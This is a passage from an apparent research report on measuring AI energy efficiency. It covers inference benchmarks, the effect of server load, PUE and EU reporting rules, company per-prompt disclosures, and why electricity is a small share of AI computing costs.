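The MLPerf Power benchmark has the strictest metering. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a separate computer controls each inference test on a server and logs readings from an approved external meter. The computer and the server synchronise their clocks so that testers can match the power readings to the work. Testers first do a trial run to find the highest current and voltage, which they use to set the meter's range. The actual test lasts at least 60 seconds. The result is given in samples per joule, where a sample is one input, such as a picture or a prompt.

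Its measurement boundary isn't entirely fair to air-cooled servers, because it includes their internal fans but not the external equipment that cools liquid-cooled servers. Tschand and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. They also reject PUE for this purpose, since an efficient building could hide an inefficient server.

The bigger problem is low participation. The 2024 paper analysed 1,841 results, but only 590 were for data centre inference. The September 2025 round had just two power submissions, one from Lenovo for a data centre system and one for a smaller device, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Submitters also choose which systems to enter and how to tune them. On two language models, samples per joule rose more than 100-fold in about a year. Chips improve by roughly 40% a year, so better software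 and a different selection of systems must account for nearly all of the rise.

ML.ENERGY is more useful to someone deciding how to run a model. It tests many settings and recommends the one that uses the least energy while meeting a given speed requirement. Chung, Liu and colleagues report that these recommendations sometimes saved more than 40% of the energy without changing what the model computes. In one of their tests, adding a second GPU reduced total energy use because the extra memory let the batch grow from 64 requests to 2,048. Version 3.0 added reasoning tasks and B200 chips, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026).

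AI Energy Score is meant to work like the energy label on a refrigerator, with stars for efficiency. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* introduced it with 166 models and ten tasks. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, every test runs on H100s and counts only GPU energy. The stars are relative to the other models on the leaderboard at the time, so a model could lose a star when more efficient ones are added. Text models are rated only against others in their size class, so a large model with five stars may use more energy than a small one with two.

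The rule for awarding stars is also ambiguous. Hugging Face describes it as dividing the range of energy use into five equal bands, but adds that the lowest 20% of models get five stars. If one model used 101 watt-hours and the rest used between 1 and 20, equal bands would give five stars to every model except that one, while the 20% rule would give five stars to only a fifth of the models.

Models may also rank differently when tested on one query at a time than when running on a busy server. In Yang and Armour's test of single requests, the energy penalty varied more than sixfold, which is enough to reverse the order of two models.

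Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement about how much energy reasoning adds. Fortune (2025) reported an AI Energy Score result in which models used 30 times as much energy with reasoning as without it, averaged over 1,000 prompts. (The article says "power", but a total over 1,000 answers is energy.) Chung and colleagues found a 25-fold difference, but they compared reasoning problems with ordinary conversation. Yang and Armour found a factor of 3.7 when they compared the same model on the same questions with and without reasoning. Many of those questions were mathematics and programming problems, which tend to need long answers even without a thinking mode.

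Outsiders can't test closed models without the company's help, though AI Energy Score lets companies test their own in a sealed software environment. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) therefore calls on the leading developers to publish independently verifiable energy figures for specific tasks.

### Yang and Armour's comparison of 86 models

Yang and Armour measured energy and quality together in October 2026. They tested 86 open models from 11 families, with up to 400 billion weights. They ran some models with and without thinking, or at several levels of effort, for a total of 134 configurations (the paper's conclusion says 136). The seven benchmarks covered following instructions, general knowledge, graduate-level science, two levels of mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The six hardware platforms ranged from a consumer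 graphics card to a server with eight H100s.

The main comparison divided the models into three groups by memory requirement and ran each group on one platform. A configuration was on the efficient frontier if no other in its group scored at least as well for the same energy or less. Only 21 of the 82 configurations were on it. The rest used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy, depending on the group, as an alternative that scored at least as well. In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with thinking scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours for an average benchmark run, while Google's Gemma 4 26B without thinking scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

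This is good evidence that many users could save a lot of energy by changing models. But the scores are averages over seven benchmarks, so someone who only needs help with programming might have good reason to choose a model off the frontier. The frontier is fairly stable, since 16 of its 21 models remained on it whichever benchmark Yang and Armour left out.

Thinking produced the highest score in every group, but a configuration without thinking came within five points of the top while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. The benefit varied by model family: NVIDIA's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points from thinking, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7.

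Some of those losses came from the length limit. With thinking on, 17% of answers reached the limit, compared with 3% with thinking off, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counted as wrong. When Yang and Armour raised the limit for four models, scores on competition mathematics rose by 7 to 25 points, and energy use was 1.1 to 6.1 times as high. One model went from last of the four to first. The average 3.7-fold increase in energy use from thinking, and the effect of thinking on scores, therefore depend on the length limit.

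Counting tokens was a poor substitute for measuring energy, as it put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order. Two Gemma models produced nearly the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Only ten of the 25 configurations on the energy frontiers were also on the token frontiers. The model with the shortest answers, or the smallest bill where the price depends on tokens, therefore won't necessarily use the least energy.

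Yang and Armour found that FP8 cut energy use by about a quarter overall, with savings of 21% on the H100 server and 31% on the workstation card, while scores fell by a median of only 0.15 points. Gao and colleagues found much larger drops in scores among companies that serve the model gpt-oss-120B. The services they classed as FP8 or "Turbo" scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and nine points lower on a harder one. Yang and Armour used FP8 versions from the models' own developers, who may have converted them more carefully. The commercial services could also have differed in ways other than precision.

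Across four hardware platforms, the same configurations used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much GPU energy as on the reference card, but the order of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the same order). A buyer can therefore use one laboratory's ranking with some confidence, but shouldn't expect a model to use the same amount of energy on another machine.

Among models that solved at least 80% of the competition mathematics problems, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours, a factor of 33, although some of that difference comes from running them on different hardware. Including the weakest models raises the top of the range to 815 watt-hours, because they got almost nothing right and the measure divides energy by accuracy.

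Newer models scored higher, but energy per point scored showed no clear trend. When a developer replaced a model with a successor of the same size, the median change was a 3% reduction. The sample contains few models from before mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about longer periods. The study's main results apply only to fully loaded servers, and real services are often much less busy.

### The effect of load

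Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) points out that an AI cluster's output can vary widely depending on how its operator configures and uses it. Bernhard and Yardimci (2026) needed to measure this effect to estimate the emissions of individual requests in *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with increasing numbers of simultaneous requests and recorded each GPU's power.

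| GPU | Joules per token, few requests | Joules per token, full load | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 3.51 | 0.123 | 28.5-fold |
| H100 (2022) | 3.37 | 0.104 | 32-fold |

Load affected energy use per token far more than the choice of chip did. At full load, the H100 used 15% less energy per token than the A100, but with few requests the difference was only 4%. A fully loaded A100 was 27 times as efficient as a nearly idle H100. This factor will differ for other models, and Yang and Armour found an average of 6.6 for much larger ones.

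Even a few quiet periods can dominate a service's average. If one token in ten comes from a nearly empty H100 and the rest from a full one, the average is

$$0.1\times3.37+0.9\times0.104=0.43\ \text{joules per token}$$

which is four times the figure at full load. Tests on a full server, such as ML.ENERGY's, therefore give a lower limit for what a service with quiet hours would use. Tests with one request at a time are too pessimistic for a large service. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a Microsoft study, concludes that many public estimates are too high partly because they extrapolate from limited benchmarks and miss the savings possible at scale.

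### Checking a published figure

Since joules per token can legitimately vary by a factor of 30 or more, a mistake can be hard to notice. Gao and colleagues state that an H100 uses roughly 0.1 to 1 watt-hour to produce one token. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, give 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, and use 0.0005 in their calculations. Converting everything to joules makes the comparison easier:

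| Source | Type of figure | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, text | Stated without a calculation | 360–3,600 |
| Gao and colleagues, results for gpt-oss-120B | Modelled | 0.18–0.62 |
| Litowitz and colleagues | Taken from Epoch AI | 0.36–7.2 |
| Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B on a B200 | Measured, full batches | 0.15–0.31 |
| Bernhard and Yardimci, Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 | Measured, full to nearly empty | 0.10–3.4 |
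| Yang and Armour, larger models on eight H100s | Measured, one request at a time | 9.8–33 |

The range in *Token Arena*'s text is far above every measurement, including those for large models on almost empty servers. It is also inconsistent with the speeds reported in the same paper. An H100 drawing 700 watts would take half a second to five seconds to use that much energy on one token, but the services delivered 248 to 2,988 tokens per second to a single user. The intended unit may have been watt-hours per thousand tokens, which would give a plausible 0.36 to 3.6 joules per token.

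National totals provide another check on the figure of 0.1 watt-hours per token. According to Litowitz and colleagues, Google's models were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025. At 0.1 watt-hours per token, that would take 98 TWh a month (one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), but all AI in the United States used only 53 to 76 TWh in all of 2024. Many of Google's tokens were input, which takes less energy to process, but this can't explain such a large gap.

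Litowitz and colleagues give a credible range, but their choice of 1.8 joules per token within it affects their conclusions. They estimate that the 326 TWh American AI might use in 2028 could produce 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year. If each token instead took the 0.151 joules measured for Qwen 3 32B, multiplied by 2.3 to cover the rest of the facility, the same electricity would produce about five times as many.

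Separately, *Token Arena*'s figures for correct answers rely on estimated energy use, because Gao and colleagues couldn't meter the companies' servers. They multiplied each chip's rated power by an assumed utilisation of 70% and the PUE, then divided by the token rate. They describe choosing 70% rather than 90% as cautious because it errs towards higher energy, but it lowers the estimate by 22%.

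For the most efficient service, they adjust the result for the number of users sharing the chip and get 0.18 joules per token. Their formula for correct answers then gives

$$\frac{0.18\times2{,}900}{0.78}\approx670\ \text{joules}$$

but their results table lists 6.2 joules. They attribute the difference to sharing and batch size, although the 0.18 joules already includes an adjustment for sharing. To reach 6.2 joules at that rate, the model would have to solve each reasoning problem in about 27 tokens instead of 2,900. The paper reports a 6.2-fold difference between the best and worst services and argues that no plausible modelling error could be that large. The discrepancy in its own example is more than 100-fold.

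## What do data centres and AI companies report, and what is left out?

Outsiders have to estimate the energy use of commercial AI services because they can't meter the servers. The companies that own the servers can, but they mostly publish the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of their buildings. A few have also published an energy figure for a typical prompt. They rarely report how much computing work they get per unit of energy.

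### Why PUE became the standard

The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced PUE in 2007, and it spread because it is easy to calculate. An operator needs one meter reading for the whole site and one for the computing equipment. Neither requires knowing what the servers are doing, which matters in colocation, where tenants own the servers. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of colocation providers record their PUE but only 22% record server utilisation. Among operators of all kinds, 79% record PUE and 37% record server utilisation.

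Measuring PUE also drew attention to waste that was cheap to fix. The average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 as operators separated hot air from cold, covered gaps in their racks and stopped overcooling their rooms. Progress since then has been slow and has come mostly from new buildings. The 2026 average is 1.52, and 27% of respondents work in data centres more than 15 years old.

That average gives a small server room the same weight as a giant campus. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the average at 1.36 when larger sites count for more, which is a better guide to total electricity use. For example, if ten sites of 1 MW have a PUE of 1.6 and one site of 20 MW has a PUE of 1.2, the simple average is 1.56, but the average weighted by megawatts is 1.33.

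The best operators are well below both. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average PUE of 1.09 across Google's fleet. The server in the worked example would need 15.5 kW from the grid at a PUE of 1.52 and 11.1 kW at Google's average.

### Better chips can make PUE worse

Suppose a site's computers draw 10 MW and its cooling and other overhead draw 2 MW. Its PUE is 12/10, or 1.20. The operator then installs more efficient chips that do the same work with 8 MW, while the overhead stays at 2 MW. The site now uses 17% less electricity, but its PUE has risen to 10/8, or 1.25, which is worse. In practice, some of the overhead would shrink with the computing load. If half of it shrank in proportion, the PUE would still rise, to about 1.23.

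PUE makes up only part of a site's efficiency:

$$\frac{\text{work}}{\text{facility energy}}=\frac{\text{work}}{\text{computing energy}}\times\frac{1}{\text{PUE}}$$

In the example, the first term on the right rises by 25% and PUE rises by 4%, so the site does 20% more work per joule. The PUE alone doesn't show the 25% rise.

Some reductions in PUE also come from shifting energy use from cooling to computing. In a warmer room, the cooling plant uses less electricity, but the server fans may spin faster, and their energy counts as computing. Operators can also cool a building with little electricity by evaporating water, but this increases water use. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* found that thirteen of the twenty largest operators publish fleet averages for both PUE and water use. Some of them count all the water they withdraw, while others count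 only the part they don't return. At Google, the water not returned is 80% of the water withdrawn.

Climate and the required level of reliability also affect PUE. Donnellan and colleagues therefore recommend it for tracking one site over time or trends in large samples, but not for comparing a few different sites. Rodriguez's *Dial It In*, an undated post on NVIDIA's blog, quotes Christian Belady, the engineer who came up with PUE, as saying that it "has run its course". NVIDIA has an interest in measures that reward better chips, but Belady's point follows from how PUE is calculated.

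### Google's measurement of a prompt

Elsworth and colleagues measured the energy of text prompts to Google's Gemini app on the machines that actually served them. They identified every model behind the app, including small ones that classify prompts or decide which model should answer, and the machines assigned to each model. They then took readings from the machines' power supplies and recorded how long each machine was busy or idle. The energy for one model is

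$$E_{\text{total}}=\sum_{\text{machine, hour}}P_{\text{total}}\times t_{\text{total}}\times\text{PUE}$$

where *P* is a machine's average power during the hour and *t* is the time for which it was assigned to the model, including idle time. Dividing by the number of prompts over a day or longer gives the energy per prompt. For May 2025 the median was 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The shares below don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

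| Component | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while active | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The total is about 1.7 times the energy of the active AI chips. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours for comparison with laboratory benchmarks. The total is larger than this figure partly because it has a wider boundary, which accounts for a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the narrower figure uses only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, where the machines were busier. A benchmark that meters only the chips on a full server can therefore be too low, both because it omits other energy use and because machines in normal service may be less busy.

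The measurement excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the network. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the network inside the data centre uses negligible energy for a text prompt, which is plausible because a few pages of text contain very little data. Excluding training matters more to anyone who wants to know the energy use of the whole service, though it is the right choice for a study of inference.

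### What the median hides

Google's median figure is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the energy of the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They then counted prompts up the list until they reached half of the total, and reported the average for the model at that point. The figure therefore leaves out the differences between one model's prompts and how much energy the models higher up the list use.

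Take an invented service with three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.24 |
| Medium | 30% | 1.0 |
| Large | 10% | 10 |

The median by Google's method is 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 1.44, six times as much. If the large model's average doubled, the service would use 69% more energy and the median would stay the same. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts with very long texts, or on underused machines, would distort a mean. The median is a good choice for describing a typical user's prompt, but someone planning a power supply needs the mean and the number of prompts, and the paper reports neither. It also omits the length of the answers, so readers can't convert the result into joules per token.

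The method also makes it harder to interpret the paper's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller machines. But the median can drop suddenly when a company moves the middle prompt to a smaller model, even if every model uses as much energy as before. The paper lists smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the causes of the gain, so some of it probably came from this. The saving is still real when the user gets an equally good answer.

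A 33-fold reduction also implies that the median prompt took about 7.9 watt-hours in May 2024. The paper presents 0.24 watt-hours as much lower than many public estimates. One of the most cited estimates, published by Alex de Vries in 2023, was about 3 watt-hours for a prompt to GPT-3.5, less than half of what Google's reduction implies for May 2024.

### Other companies' figures

OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, also published figures in the summer of 2025. Elsworth and colleagues summarise both.

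| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 1.14 g of CO₂-equivalent and 45 ml of water |
| What it describes | Text prompt, median by model | "Average" prompt | Answer of 400 tokens |
| Boundary | Servers, idle machines and building | Not stated | Lifecycle assessment |
| Main omission | Mean and length of answer | Method | Energy |

OpenAI's figure comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. It is 42% higher than Google's, but the comparison has no value unless we know which equipment Altman counted. If he counted only the active chips, applying Google's ratio of 1.72 would raise his figure to 0.58 watt-hours. If his figure is a mean for the whole facility, OpenAI's service could easily use less energy per prompt than Google's, whose mean is unknown.

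Of the three disclosures, only Mistral's gives the length of the answer. Its carbon figure can't be converted into energy, however, because the conversion depends on how the company accounts for its electricity. Google's data centres emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024 based on the local grids, but 94 grams after Google subtracted its purchases of clean energy. At those two rates, Mistral's 1.14 grams would correspond to 3.3 and 12.1 watt-hours. Both would be too high if Mistral's assessment included emissions from making the hardware, as lifecycle assessments normally do.

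All three figures describe a short exchange with a chatbot. Bahi's typical value for a coding-agent task, 150 watt-hours, is 625 times Google's median. As more work shifts to agents, a figure for the median text prompt covers a smaller share of the electricity used.

### What European law requires

The main reporting duty is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which implements part of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. It applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, or about 49 of the servers in the worked example. Operators had to submit their first report by September 2024 and must now report by 15 May each year. They report the site's total energy use, the computing equipment's energy use, water use, reused heat and renewable electricity. From these the European Commission calculates PUE and three other ratios, for water, heat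 reuse and renewables. None of the four measures computing work per unit of energy.

Operators do have to report the total capacity of their servers, which is the sum of the performance scores that manufacturers declare under SERT, a standard test for servers. Dividing that capacity by the site's computing energy would not supply the missing ratio, because a server has the same capacity whether it works all year or stands idle, but uses less energy when idle. With the idle and working power that Latif and colleagues measured at Brookhaven, a site whose servers did nothing would score more than four times as high as one that ran them constantly. Operators also have to report capacity only for servers installed since the regulation took effect, while the energy figure covers all servers.

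The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential.

That will change under a new rating scheme, which the Commission put forward on 21 September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the July draft by the law firm Linklaters, describes a public label for each site with grades from A to G for PUE and for water use. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

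The draft energy grades are based on PUE, so they share its weakness. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), class B ends at a PUE of 1.25. The site with 10 MW of computing and 2 MW of overhead would be in class B. If better chips cut its computing load to 7.5 MW and the overhead stayed the same, its PUE would rise to 1.27 and its grade would drop to C, although it would be using 21% less electricity. The separate water grade does at least show the trade-off between water and power. A site with Google's fleet averages, a PUE of 1.09 and 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, would get an A for energy and a G for water.

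The grades could also shift because the July draft requires operators to measure computing energy at the rack, closer to the servers than before. Some electricity is lost in the cables and transformers before it reaches the rack, and those losses would now count as overhead. That should make PUE values worse, although Linklaters expects them to improve. If a site draws 12 MW, of which 10 MW leaves the backup power system and 9.8 MW reaches the racks, its PUE goes from 1.20 to 1.22.

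In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), Uptime Institute objected in April that the label ignores the efficiency of the computing equipment. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), explains that it used only data that operators already report, to avoid adding to their burden. The draft estimates that going from Europe's average PUE of 1.6 to an achievable 1.2 would save a site 25% of its electricity. That makes PUE a reasonable place to start with older buildings, but it does little to distinguish between new AI data centres, many of which are already near 1.2. According to Linklaters, the Commission has to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and will consider adding indicators of equipment performance then.

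The AI Act comes closer to requiring a measure of computation per unit of energy. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources used in training, for example in FLOP, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Dividing the computation by the energy would give FLOP per joule. But a developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources, and the ratio then just reproduces the efficiency the developer assumed. Regulators can request this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

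### The case for FLOPS per MWh

In the Uptime Institute note *AI's growth calls for useful IT efficiency metrics*, Davis (2025) proposes that operators calculate the missing ratio themselves. An operator adds up the maximum speed of its servers in trillions of FLOP/s (TFLOPS), multiplies by their average utilisation, and divides by the megawatt-hours they used over the same period. Davis considers many organisations well equipped to do this, although only 37% of the operators surveyed by Donnellan and colleagues record server utilisation. The result would show the benefit of replacing old servers or using existing ones more fully, which PUE can't show. Davis adds that tracking such a figure can satisfy some regulatory requirements in some jurisdictions, but doesn't name them.

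The unit needs correcting, though. TFLOPS is a rate, so dividing it by an amount of energy gives a result that depends on the length of the period. The worked server averages 3,165 TFLOPS. It uses 0.245 MWh in a day, which gives 12,900 TFLOPS per MWh, and 1.71 MWh in a week, which gives 1,850. A site that ran identically in January and February would appear 11% more efficient in February because the month is shorter. The remedy is to multiply the rate by the number of seconds and count operations:

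$$\frac{3.165\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times86{,}400\ \text{s}}{0.245\ \text{MWh}}\approx1.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP per MWh}$$

This is the 0.31 trillion FLOP per joule of the worked server in larger units, and it is the same for any period.

Davis also warns against reading such a figure without context. The number format matters most, and Davis recommends always using the supplier's 32-bit rate. That makes the figures consistent, but a new chip could be twice as fast as its predecessor in the 8-bit arithmetic that AI uses and still have the same 32-bit rate. Davis's rule for converting between formats is that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. By that rule, the H100 would be eight times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, but NVIDIA's data sheet gives a factor of 30.

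Utilisation is just as easy to get wrong. Monitoring software gave a figure of 93% for the GPUs at Brookhaven, but this is the share of time they were busy, not how much arithmetic they did. An operator who multiplied peak speed by 93% would report 2.3 times as much work as one who used the 40% of peak FLOP/s from the worked server example.

FLOP per MWh can fall when software saves energy, even if the operations are counted perfectly. Suppose new software answers the same requests with half the arithmetic, so that the Brookhaven server works half the time and idles for the rest. Its average power falls by 38%, from 7.92 kW to 4.89 kW, but its operations fall by 50%, so its FLOP per MWh drops by 19%. PUE can likewise get worse when chips become more efficient. Davis advises using FLOP per MWh mainly to track one facility over time, which is sensible as long as the software stays roughly the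 same. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on computing efficiency whom Rodriguez also interviewed, prefers a set of benchmarks for common AI tasks, including tokens per joule.

### What a comparable disclosure would state

A reader who wants to compare two services needs to know what work each did, how much energy it took, and which equipment the meter covered. Elsworth and colleagues show the value of listing the components separately, since anyone who prefers a narrower boundary can then subtract the rest. They also show why a company should publish the mean and the total output alongside any median. For the worked server, with the 5,000 tokens per second and 500-token answers assumed earlier, a disclosure for one day might contain the following:

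| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of work | Text answers, by a named model with a published quality score |
| Output | 864,000 answers, 432 million tokens |
| Length of answers | Mean of 500 tokens, with the spread |
| Number format and utilisation | Dense BF16, 40% of peak FLOP/s |
| GPU energy | 134 kWh |
| Energy of the rest of the server | 110 kWh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 61 kWh |
| Idle time | None |
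| Source of the energy figures | Rated power and an assumed PUE, without a meter |

From these entries, a reader could calculate 0.35 watt-hours per answer, 2.55 joules per token or 8.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per MWh for the whole facility. The reader could also see from the last entry in the table that the energy is probably overstated, in which case the first two figures are too high and the third is too low.

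A company like Google, which owns both its buildings and its models, could fill in the whole table. In a colocation site, the landlord has the readings for the building and the tenant knows what the servers did, so they would have to combine their data. The tenant may refuse, because competitors could use its output and utilisation figures to work out how much business it has.

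## Is electricity expensive enough to make efficiency pay?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computation, so the electricity bill may give operators little reason to reduce their servers' energy use, even when they know how much energy the servers use.

The training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7.0 million GPU-hours and 11.2 GWh on the server in the worked example. At $2.65 per GPU-hour, the GPU time costs $18.6 million. The electricity costs $0.9 million, or 4.8% of that. Rental prices normally include electricity, so a company that owns the servers pays the $0.9 million out of the $18.6 million it could charge to rent them out.

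| | At $0.08 per kWh | At $0.15 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | $18.6 million | $18.6 million |
| Electricity | $0.9 million | $1.7 million |
| Electricity as a share of GPU time | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Saving from halving energy use | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Halving energy use, which takes chip makers about two years at their usual pace, would save 2.4% of this run's cost. Raising utilisation from 40% to 41% of peak would save as much, because the run would need 2.4% fewer GPU-hours. With the lower estimate of 9.1 GWh for the same run, electricity is only 3.9% of the cost.

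### Current rents and published cost models

Electricity's share of the cost of renting a GPU depends on the rental price. In mid-October 2026, the index of H100 deals reported by EconoTimes was $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% from a month earlier. Electricity would be 4.7% of that price, and 3.6% of the median advertised rate of $3.53. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose over the year while token prices fell. More recently the market has weakened, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply of chips. Electricity's share will rise if rents keep falling, but it would reach 10% only if the rent fell to $1.28 an hour.

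Rents also depend on how long the customer commits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the financial newsletter *Adding It Up*, compares contract revenue per megawatt. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure could earn $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. The cloud company CoreWeave earns about that much on three-to-six-month contracts. Five-year contracts bring in only $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt.

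These prices include the owner's profit, so electricity is a larger share of the owner's costs than of the rent. Epoch AI models the annual cost of a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, owned by one of the large cloud companies. It spreads the cost of each purchase over the item's life and includes the return investors require. Each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the annual cost, and each dollar spent on the building adds 13 cents. The data centre's total cost is $8.5 billion a year. It uses 7.1 TWh of electricity a year, assuming an average load of 71% and a PUE of 1.14. At the model's price of 8.34 cents per kWh, that electricity costs $0.59 billion.

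The contract rows below use the electricity price and PUE from the worked server example. At those values, running a megawatt of computing equipment all year costs $876,000 in electricity. The Epoch AI rows use the figures from Epoch AI's model.

| Basis | Million dollars per MW per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts of three to six months | 40 | 2% |
| Worked server, rented all year | 18.2 | 4.8% |
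| Contracts of five years | 9.7–18.7 | 5–9% |
| Epoch AI, if computing equipment lasts three years | 13 | 4.5% |
| Epoch AI, standard assumptions | 8.5 | 7.0% |
| Epoch AI, if computing equipment lasts seven years | 7 | 8.4% |

The contracts may count megawatts differently, so their rows are approximate. But electricity's share is below 10% in every row, so halving energy use would save less than 5%.

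In the Carnegie Endowment report *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) reach a similar result from the investor's perspective. They model a 100 MW site in the United States that is worth about $10 billion over its life. A 50% rise in electricity prices would reduce its value by $221 million. If the effect is symmetrical, halving the site's energy use would add roughly the same amount, about 2.2% of its value. Opening the site a year late would cost $543 million. They acknowledge that the model relies on many contestable assumptions, but the conclusion would change only if the model understated the effect of electricity prices several times over.

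### NVIDIA's figure of 40%

NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* says power can account for a much larger share, 40%, of an AI data centre's operating expenses. NVIDIA doesn't show how it calculated this figure. In data centre cost models, "operating expenses" usually means running costs such as electricity, maintenance and staff, and excludes the purchase of servers and buildings.

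On that reading, the figure is compatible with the others. If the $0.59 billion of electricity in Epoch AI's model were 40% of operating expenses, those expenses would total about $1.5 billion a year. The remaining $7.0 billion would be the cost of capital equipment and buildings, so electricity would be only 7% of the total. Electricity would have to cost about $0.67 per kWh to make up 40% of the rent of the server in the worked example.

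Someone who quotes the 40% figure without saying what it is a percentage of could conclude that halving energy use cuts costs by a fifth. NVIDIA argues for efficiency less because it lowers electricity bills than because a more efficient server can produce more to sell at sites with a fixed power supply.

### Savings that slow the server down

Saving energy can be worthwhile even when electricity is a small share of total cost. If the site in Epoch AI's model cut its energy use by a tenth without reducing its output, it would save $59 million a year, enough to pay a large team of engineers. Chung, Liu and colleagues found energy savings by changing a server's settings, and some of these didn't reduce output either.

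Saving electricity can lose money if it slows the computers down. Cutting the example server's power by 20% saves 20 cents an hour, but losing 1% of its output costs 21 cents an hour, if the output is worth what the server rents for. Even at $0.15 per kWh, the operator would lose money if the same power cut reduced output by more than 1.8%.

### Operations per dollar

Buying more efficient hardware is harder to justify than changing settings, because the new chips cost money. Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues (2025), in *CEO-DC*, studied when the saving in electricity is large enough to pay for them. The name stands for "Carbon and Economy Optimization in Data Centers". Their measure is price efficiency, the number of operations obtained per dollar, which they calculate separately for electricity and hardware:

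$$PE_{\text{operational}}=\frac{R}{P\times\text{PUE}\times c}\qquad PE_{\text{capital}}=\frac{R\times T}{K}$$

Here *R* is the chip's speed in FLOP/s, *P* its power, *c* the price of electricity, *T* the chip's working life and *K* its purchase price. The total follows from adding the cost per operation of each part:

$$PE=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{PE_{\text{operational}}}+\dfrac{1}{PE_{\text{capital}}}}$$

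The server in the worked example performs 11.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per dollar of electricity. For the hardware, Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues use a price of $33,000 for an H100, plus $875 for its share of the server. Over four years of constant use, that comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of hardware. Counting hardware and electricity together, the server performs 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

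The total is close to the capital figure because most of the cost is hardware. Doubling the server's FLOP per joule at the same speed would raise the total by only 6%, while halving the price of the hardware would raise it by 79%. Electricity is 12% of the cost here, a higher share than in the other comparisons, because this calculation leaves out the building, the network, financing and profit.

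### Why old chips stay in use

When an owner considers replacing a chip, the old one's purchase price no longer matters, because the money has gone. Keeping the old chip costs only its electricity (and some maintenance, which the study leaves out). The new chip costs electricity plus its purchase price. Replacement therefore saves money only if

$$PE(\text{new})>PE_{\text{operational}}(\text{old})$$

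This test is hard to pass. An H100 in the server in the worked example uses 13 cents of electricity an hour, so its owner gains by running it for anyone who will pay more than that.

Replacing H100s with B200s would cost far more than it saved in electricity. According to the data sheets, a B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in dense BF16, so it could replace about 2.3 H100s. Those H100s would use about $10,000 of electricity over four years, while a B200 with its share of a server costs about $45,000. Even if the B200 used no electricity, the savings would cover less than a quarter of its price.

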